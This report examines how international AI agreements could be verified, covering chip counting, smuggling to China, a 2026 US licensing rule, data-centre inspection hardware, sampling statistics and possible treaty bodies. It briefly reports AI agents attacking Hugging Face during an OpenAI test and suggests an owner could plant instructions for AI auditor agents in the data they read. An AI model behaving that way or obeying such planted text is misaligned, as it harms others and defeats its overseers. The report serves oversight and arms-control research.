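Monitoring electricity use is much less useful for finding a small secret data centre than a large one. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a cluster of this size could be hidden inside an ordinary one. A state could also power the cluster without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

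Intelligence agencies can look for what the other methods miss by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. A good source could reveal what a cluster is for, which no image can show. But the other side can plant false information, and agencies make mistakes, as the United States did over Iraq's weapons in 2002. A government may also be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, so it may not convince anyone else. Scher and Thiergart would use intelligence alongside chip tracking and inspections, and don't expect verification to rely mainly on the hunt for secret data centres.

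### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. A run of that size and length would need

10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

The chips would draw about 400 megawatts in total, at 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server. Huawei's campus at Horinger would take about a year to do the same run. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger and could finish in under four weeks.

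Newer chips do more work for each unit of power. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, or 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so the figure of 3 × 10²⁷ operations in the last row is an assumption about a large run in 2026.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power before cooling |
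|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations on H100s | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations on B200s | 116,000 | 240 megawatts |
| 3 × 10²⁷ operations on B200s | 347,000 | 730 megawatts |

Cooling would typically add another 20% to 40%, which brings the last run to nearly a gigawatt. No country could easily hide that in one place. But a cheat willing to wait could use fewer chips for longer. Over 300 days, the same run would need a third of the chips and power.

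Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. They also report that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. The next table applies both rates to a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days | Power using H100s | Power using the latest chips |
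|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | 400 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 megawatts | 84 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 18 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 megawatts | 4 megawatts |

After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model with less power than the 5,000-chip cluster that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide. The threefold rate of improvement in algorithms is a 2024 estimate, made before AI did much of the research. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, the number of chips needed would fall by the same factor in 18 months.

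Over time, a fixed compute limit would allow increasingly capable models, so governments would have to lower it regularly, and each reduction would make breaches harder to detect. The most capable models will probably still need the largest clusters, so outside counting is much better for judging whether a rival could be ahead of everyone else than for keeping a known dangerous capability permanently out of reach.

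### What outside counting misses

A state that wanted to hide a large run could spread it over many sites. It could split 290,000 H100s across 58 sites, each with 5,000 chips and using about 7 megawatts. Epoch acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute that it doesn't see. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart note that a government could easily tolerate a penalty of, say, 30%. These sites would be undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres that a party has not reported to those checking it.

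An observer who counts rented chips correctly may still credit them to the wrong country. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes. A satellite would have shown only a Malaysian data centre. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially, though Chinese customers rented only some of them.

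Counting chips does little to limit work that needs few of them, such as research on algorithms. Even with a perfect count, inspectors would have to examine the workloads to find out what the chips are being used for.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

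Epoch reached it in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of them. One is an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers made by the American company Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that a co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. Epoch then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It guessed, partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. These adjustments gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

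The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each sells, and gives about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses about what nobody has seen. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025).

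Even the low end of Epoch's range would be enough chips for the 10²⁷-operation run in 100 days, if someone could bring them all together. Smuggling has therefore made the count of China's chips uncertain by more than the number needed for a forbidden training run. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because coverage is so limited.

The Chinese government could probably find many of the chips smuggled into China and declare them under an agreement, since selling them is legal there. It would be more willing to do so if the United States promised not to use the declaration to punish the buyers.

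### The American licensing rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict renting AI chips as well as shipping them. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

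An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Those 760 H100s would draw around one megawatt and take more than a century to complete the 10²⁷-operation run, so the rule applies to customers far too small to detect by satellite.

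The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, which makes it harder to split a large order among several sites. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

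The duty to investigate customers, including who owns them, is the most useful part for anyone counting chips. It should produce records of who rents large amounts of compute, which satellites and customs data don't provide. But the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese customer could rent through a front company, as smugglers have done to buy chips.

### How export controls help and hurt

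Export controls make chips easier to track. They keep the most powerful chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work. They also require sellers to find out who their customers are, and they have pushed other governments to monitor chip shipments. Malaysia, for example, introduced its own permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington.

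But the controls also create some of the smuggling that makes the count less accurate. A Chinese company that can't buy chips openly may turn to a dealer who falsifies the invoice and customs record that an open sale would leave. Scher and Thiergart warn that tighter controls could also speed up China's own chip production. China would eventually have a supply chain that foreign inspectors could not trace without its permission. Epoch thinks this is some way off, and expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

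The political problem is more immediate. The November rule is openly meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, so Beijing has good reason to see American chip tracking as a way to hold China back. It could reasonably fear that any list of data centres it handed over would be used to choose targets for the next round of controls. Washington could reduce that fear by declaring its own chips on the same terms and agreeing not to use declarations to enforce export controls. It would have to give up some enforcement, but without Chinese declarations the United States could still estimate China's total only to within a factor of several.

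## Checking what data centres are computing

When a government declares a data centre to a rival, it reveals where its chips are but not whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could find out by reading the owner's code, training data and model weights, but no owner will allow that because those are the things a rival would most like to steal.

Inspectors therefore need evidence about what a data centre is computing without seeing the work itself. Cryptographers have spent decades on this kind of problem, according to Lawfare. One party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result and a proof that the right program ran on the right data.

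Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The owner really did the work that it declared.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The owner has no other large data centres.

A cheat will target the claim that is easiest to fake, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. Checking the last claim depends on tracking chips and looking for hidden sites, while checking the other three depends on what inspectors can learn inside a data centre they already know about.

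### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. They consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months.

The layer closest to the computation uses security features in the AI chip. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can keep a signed record of what the chip does. With confidential computing, several parties can feed private data to one agreed program and see only its result. These features give inspectors the fullest view of the computation, but only if the chip is secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

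Network taps are separate devices that copy data as it passes between chips, servers or buildings. Inspectors compare the copies with what the declared work should have produced. Taps can go into existing data centres, and inspectors don't have to trust the chip maker. But the links between individual chips are proprietary and carry around a terabyte a second, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced equipment. Taps between servers are easier to fit but capture less of the data. A tap there that kept everything would still fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds, so it can keep only a sample.

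Analogue sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as electricity use and heat. Inspectors re-run parts of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, estimate how much computing all of it needed, and compare that with what the sensors recorded. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the chips' activity, the owner has to explain the other 20%. But programs vary widely in efficiency, and a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity. An owner could therefore declare an inefficient program, run a more efficient one and use the time saved for undeclared work.

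The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews in which inspectors look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies. Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. Those models are old, though, and a secret project needs fewer people when AI does much of the engineering.

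The table gives one way past each layer and what might still catch the cheat.

| Layer | How a cheat could get past it | What might still catch the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Exploit a flaw or a hidden back door | Taps and sensors, which don't rely on the chip |
| Network taps | Keep the forbidden work inside one server, where the tap can't see it | Sensors, which still register the activity |
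| Analogue sensors | Disguise forbidden work as inefficient permitted work | Taps or chip records, which capture the data itself |
| Whistleblowers | Use a small, loyal team | The technical layers, which don't depend on anyone's loyalty |
| Interviews | Rehearse the answers | Technical records that contradict them |
| Intelligence agencies | Plant false information | Inspections whose results other countries can check |

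Extra layers help most if they fail independently. Three such layers, each catching half of all breaches, would together catch 87.5% of them (1 − 0.5³). But taps and sensors both need a secure place to analyse what they record, and anyone who corrupted that place would defeat both.

### One inspection from start to finish

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system built on network taps and re-runs. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, and presents the design as a draft for others to criticise. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. An inspection of that request would go like this:

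1. The request enters the data centre through an optical fibre. A tap on the fibre turns the traffic into a "hash", a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and from which nobody can work out what the data was. The tap does the same with the model's reply.
2. The hashes go to both sides. The owner computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent the inspectors nothing else.
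3. The owner stores the original traffic and lists which hashes belong to which job. It can no longer change the record without the hashes giving it away.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
5. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre. The facility holds three small computer clusters. The owner trusts one of them, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
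6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, gives the model the same request again and compares the new reply with the recorded one. It then checks the rules, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the facility. A failure might come with the hashes of the suspicious data, but never with the data itself.

If the owner can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different reply, either the owner lied about the job or there was a technical fault, and both sides investigate. If the clusters disagree, no output leaves them and the disagreement has to be investigated. A dishonest inspector could still leak one bit of information, a yes or a no, by making a cluster fail on purpose, so Cankaya would have the parties agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

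Cankaya's design uses three clusters because rivals can't easily share one. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. People who spent three decades trying to build shared electronics for nuclear inspections succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, the only parts that both sides need to trust are ones they can examine, such as a splitter made from two fused strands of glass.

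The inspectors' cluster could still use fast commercial AI chips that nobody fully trusts. A small, secure computer would send these chips the customer's request but not the recorded reply, so a corrupted chip could not copy the reply to fake a match.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the re-runs in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. One shared centre is easier to guard than a sealed facility at every site, but the owner's secrets have to be sent there, at least in encrypted form. Cankaya's proposal keeps them at the owner's site, which owners would probably prefer, but this creates many more places where something could leak.

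### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

A model given the same request twice may answer differently even if nobody has cheated, partly because chatbots are designed to use random numbers to choose among likely next words. The owner therefore has to record the starting number, or "seed", that produced the random numbers.

Rounding is a more awkward cause. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 up to 101. An AI chip does billions of such additions in parallel, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests it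 is processing together. A tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word, after which the rest of the reply may diverge.

Other customers can also affect the result because many models consist of specialised parts called experts, and a request may go to a different expert if the best one is busy. Re-running the whole batch of requests together solves this. Hardware errors are too rare to matter much. Baker and colleagues cite rates of up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's use, which would be about two a month across 100,000 chips.

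Inspectors could deal with rounding in three ways. They could require the owner to use whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result, but some owners would have to change how they run their models. They could accept small differences and use statistics to judge whether a mismatch is too large to come from rounding. That is easier for the owner, but it lets a cheat hide some information in the differences. Or they could have the owner log the details that determine the order of additions, so that the inspectors' computers can copy it exactly. Cankaya has done this with a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and argues that only one of these details, the number of requests in each batch, keeps changing while a model serves customers. The software is a slow proof of concept, but speed matters less here because inspectors re-run only a small sample and no customer is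 waiting for the answer.

### How many samples inspectors need

If a fraction p of the recorded work is forbidden, and inspectors check n random samples, the chance that they catch at least one forbidden item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% forbidden and 300 samples, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Samples checked | Chance of a catch if 1% is forbidden | Chance of a catch if 0.1% is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
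| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so 300 samples are as good for a million requests as for a trillion. Deterrence may need fewer. If the chance of detection had to exceed one in three to make cheating unprofitable, 41 samples would be enough, and if it had to exceed five in six, inspectors would need 179.

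But 1% of a very large data centre is a lot of computing. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, and 1% of that is 11,000. If algorithms keep improving at the rate estimated in 2024, in three years 11,000 H100s will be able to train a model in 100 days that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. At the largest sites, inspectors should probably look for as little as 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 samples.

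The samples also have to represent equal amounts of computing. If the owner's list counted a three-month training run as one job among millions of customer requests, inspectors who picked jobs at random would almost certainly miss it. They should pick slices of chip time instead.

If the owner leaves forbidden work out of the record, inspectors cannot catch it however many samples they take, because every sample comes from permitted work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway to address this. It would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. It would also remove places where an owner could hide a message, such as the exact timing of signals or unused fields in each data packet's labels. The gateway would not stop anyone from doing forbidden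 work inside, but it should make it very hard to get the results out unrecorded. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody runs an extra cable or carries out a drive.

Sampling also fails if the owner can predict the samples. An owner that knew in advance where 270 of the 300 samples would fall could put its forbidden work elsewhere, leaving only 30 useful samples and a 26% chance of detection. The owner therefore has to commit to the record before the inspectors choose their samples.

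The checks can miss forbidden items or raise false alarms. If they recognise a forbidden item only 80% of the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are more troublesome. If one honest re-run in a thousand fails to match, an inspection of 300 samples has a 26% chance of producing at least one mismatch at an honest data centre. A cheat could also pass off a real mismatch as a glitch. The parties would therefore have to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on follow-up checks, such as taking more samples from the same chips and hours.

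### What engineers have built and tested

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could already verify some AI agreements, such as those to pool resources for a joint project. They expected that verifying rules about what data centres compute would become possible after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because armies would not tolerate detailed inspection. Their estimates allow for some unfavourable conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites.

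According to the report, new security features in AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, because they can be simple and don't need the most advanced factories. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on such an approach, favouring add-on devices plus a checking cluster with strictly limited output.

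In the most encouraging test so far, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and the detection rate of one fell to 43% when the training was disguised in a way its examples did not include. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day, the chip alternated between serving a model and secretly training one, in bursts of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within 3 seconds, and raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

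Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the detector, which needs a reference recording of permitted work that the owner can spoil. About 28 minutes of this recording set the threshold for an alarm, and adding 90 seconds of training to that part made the detector miss one kind of disguised training completely. The detector showed no sign of a fault and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious violation would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to control the chip closely while they make the recording.

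The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters, whereas frontier models are thousands of times larger and run across many chips at once. Nobody was adjusting the disguises to beat the detector. A power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes, so inspectors would need re-runs as well.

Other parts are at different stages:

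- Confidential computing is already on sale in some AI chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as better suited to tasks on a single chip than to a full frontier training run.
- AFTUNE, a system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), hashes the records of a training job and re-runs selected parts in a protected area of a chip. Its intended users are companies that pay someone else to adapt a model. A rival government would have more reason to doubt the chip.
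- The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
- Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else, but they are slow. One system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one chip would need almost three days for 300 samples.

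More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a meeting in May, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that many are not ready for use at scale. Participants thought inspectors could soon prove which model is answering a customer, but proving how a developer trained a model was a topic for future research.

The forecast of several months for external devices therefore looks optimistic for a complete system, though hardly anyone has made the focused effort it assumes. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of designs, enough to buy about 137 H100s. Governments could test the forecast fairly cheaply by paying for a trial in one working data centre and hiring experts to try to cheat.

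### Hardware or human inspectors

Security features in the chip and devices fitted around it are both hardware-enabled mechanisms, but they differ so much in practice that it helps to compare each separately with human inspectors.

| | Features in the chip | Devices around the chip | Human inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readiness** | Some exist, but new ones would take years to spread | Perhaps months to build, but much of the analysis is unsolved | Could start soonest |
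| **Intrusiveness** | Can record everything the chip does, and the owner may have to replace chips | Needs access to cables, permanent monitoring and a place for re-runs | Needs access to buildings, records and staff |
| **Risk of espionage** | A hidden back door could expose everything, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it | Low if only hashes and verdicts leave and the owner can check each one | Inspectors remember what they see, though the owner can escort them and limit their questions |

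Devices around the chip look like the best choice for a treaty between rivals, with people doing the checking until the devices work. Harack and colleagues would not rely on interviews and inspectors alone, because people can be unreliable and create security risks. Even with working devices, inspectors would still have to check that every cable passes through a tap and that nobody has opened a sealed box, but they would learn much less from looking at cables than from reading code.

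Somebody also has to decide what the sealed facility checks for. Fixed tests reveal the least confidential material, but the people who write them have to anticipate every trick. A human auditor can follow up a suspicion but will remember the confidential material they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the auditing, since the parties could wipe the agents' memories afterwards. Each side would have to trust the agent, however, and an owner might hide instructions to it in the data it reads.

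Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need 290,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, they would cost $8.7 billion, so 1% would be $87 million.

Some proposals go further and build enforcement into the hardware. A chip could slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digital licence, so a hidden data centre would eventually become useless. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off another country's AI. China has already questioned Nvidia about alleged shutdown features, so it would hardly accept this from an American company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see the licences but not veto them.

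### Why running a model is harder to check than training one

A very large pre-training run stands out because its chips constantly exchange updates in a pattern that serving customers doesn't produce. If the rule only bans such runs, inspectors just have to establish that the chips were doing something else, without understanding the work itself.

Rules about how a developer trains a model require more checking. Inspectors can choose two neighbouring checkpoints from the run at random, repeat the training between them and see whether they get the same weights. A developer might cheat by joining the records of two different runs, so that only the step at the join is false. Random samples would probably miss that step, so inspectors would also run a quick test on every step, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. They could also require the training data to be in a random order,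 which makes it much harder to fake a training record afterwards.

Confirming which model answered a request is easier than confirming how a developer trained it, because each request is small and quick to repeat. But rules about running models usually restrict what the models are used for, and an approved model may use the same chips, software and electricity whether it is helping a chemist or a poisoner. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Software has to classify each conversation by its content, and it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one honest conversation in a thousand, checking 3,000 honest conversations would produce about three false accusations.

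Forbidden use can also be too rare for sampling to catch. Sampling works well when 1% of the work breaks the rules, but a single conversation about a pathogen could matter, and no realistic number of samples would find one among billions. A check for undeclared work can also miss dangerous behaviour that happens during declared work, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running.

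Privacy also makes checking harder, because inspectors can re-run a request only if somebody has kept it, and some customers pay for a service that stores nothing. Storage is cheap, and Baker and colleagues estimate it at about 0.01% of the cost of running the model. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days or letting large customers store their own. They would also consider exempting small customers, though a cheat might then pose as thousands of them.

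Reinforcement learning combines the difficulties of checking how a model is used and how it is trained. Much of the computing goes on the model's attempts at tasks, which look like ordinary use. Updating its weights takes a smaller share, and a cheat could try to do this on a separate, undeclared cluster. Inspectors also can't rely on shuffling the training data in advance, one of their best safeguards against a false training history, because the model produces that data during training.

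Kimpson's detector caught short bursts of training between periods of ordinary use, so reinforcement learning on a single chip might not escape it. Reinforcement learning spread across sites would be a much harder test. Missing such training would matter for pacing AI development, because much recent progress has come from post-training. A cap on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to check, because AI agents doing research use chips in the same way as models answering any other requests. Inspectors could confirm which model the agents used and how much computing they consumed, but would still have to read the work, or rely on evaluators inside the company, to learn whether the agents were building their successor.

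## Choosing the forum and the inspecting body for states

Even a perfect device for checking a data centre would need people to run it, so governments would have to decide who employs the inspectors, who provides the third computer cluster in Cankaya's sealed facility, and who is told when a check fails. An international AI body could do several different jobs, and these need different members and rules. That is a reason not to give them all to one organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

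| Job | What the body needs | Design that suits it | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assess evidence** | Independent scientists from many countries, using sources they can publish | A panel open to all states | A UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* |
| **Set standards** | Staff who can test frontier models | A club of national institutes that others can join | A network whose ten founders did not include China |
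| **Carry urgent messages** | Staff on duty day and night, and agreed formats | A direct line between rivals | A US-China channel, agreed in September |
| **Inspect** | A legal right of entry, and inspectors whom both rivals accept | Mutual inspections, or an agency | Nothing |
| **Develop AI jointly** | Money, chips, strong security and shared control | A joint laboratory | Nothing |

Some of these jobs also conflict. Scientists who assess evidence should publish as much as they can, while inspectors have to keep secrets. A government will hesitate to report an accident to an organisation that might punish it, just as American pilots once hesitated to report theirs. No company would welcome inspectors whose colleagues were building a competing model.

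### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into law, and its own regulator supervises its companies.
3. The organisation assesses the laws and the regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
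4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. After some lead time, a country can keep its certificate only if its laws include these trade restrictions.

The last step is optional, but it makes the scheme much stronger. Countries usually hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this scheme, enforcement would be automatic unless countries acted together to prevent it. The scheme also protects company secrets, because developers would deal with their own country's regulator rather than foreign inspectors. Countries that lacked a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

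A similar system already exists in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of their airlines. After it publicly flagged serious concerns about Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand overhauled its regulator, and the organisation removed the flag in October 2017. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

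A good regulator can approve a dangerous product. The US Federal Aviation Administration was among the most respected regulators in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes then killed 346 people. AI regulators would probably depend on developers' expertise at least as much.

Certification would also be a weak restraint on the most powerful countries. Thailand gave in because it needed access to Japan and South Korea more than they needed Thailand. Few countries could do without American AI. Countries would also struggle to enforce the import ban, since a customs officer can't tell whether a foreign model helped design a car. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not what governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. It is better suited to bringing other countries into an agreement than to restraining the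 United States and China.

### An agency backed by a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows more directly from nuclear treaties. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would then bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

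Belfield would build both gradually. The agency could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, which would first test models, then agree on common safeguards, and only later monitor whether countries applied them. The chip agreement would begin with a registry that gave each advanced chip a unique number, and later add random audits and security features in the chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, but a registry would be useful even on its own.

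The plan is more practical than it sounds because the AI chip supply chain is concentrated. According to Belfield, many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Regulators could also focus on the 5 to 10 companies that can afford frontier training.

Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on ever larger training runs, and accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case. Belfield also expects the threshold for scrutiny, 10²⁶ operations in 2024, to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. That would keep the burden on companies low, but the threshold would have to fall to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach.

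Withholding chips is also a weak threat against a country that already can't buy the best ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said these companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own supply. For the bargain to attract Beijing, Washington would have to offer members better chips, but its policy is moving away from that.

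### A joint laboratory

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a laboratory that the United States would run with its allies and leading companies. It would begin with a pilot project, absorb the other frontier projects if the pilot went well, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this approach could be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large companies or separate national projects.

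If every country joined a single joint laboratory, inspection would be much simpler, because any very large training run elsewhere would be a breach. Having fewer competitors can also reduce the pressure to cut corners, as it did in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. But in that model, hostile teams took large risks when each knew how capable the other was, even when there were only two of them, and an allied laboratory and a Chinese one would watch each other closely. Merging the allies' projects would therefore help much less if it left two hostile blocs racing.

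Rival states have worked together to build large scientific machines, but slowly. China, the United States, Russia, the European Union and three other partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They planned to switch it on in about 2016, but research is now due to start in 2034. ITER's partners are supposed to share what they learn, whereas a laboratory with the world's most dangerous model would have to keep much of its work secret. The laboratory's managers would hold extraordinary power, and few of the people affected could vote them out.

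### What earlier inspectors found and missed

None of the proposed AI bodies has a track record, but several arms-control and environmental treaties do.

| Arrangement | Staff and inspections | What it found or confirmed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA safeguards** | About 280 inspectors; some 3,000 inspections and other visits a year, covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations | Signs in 1992 that North Korea had understated its plutonium | Iraq's weapons programme before 1991 |
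| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | About 500 staff; around 240 industrial inspections in a normal year | The destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared | Parts of Syria's programme that it had not declared |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | About four staff; no inspections | Nothing | A Soviet programme that employed tens of thousands of people |
| **New START (United States and Russia)** | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side; 328 in total | Whether the number of warheads on chosen missiles matched the declarations | No large breach of the limits that is publicly known |
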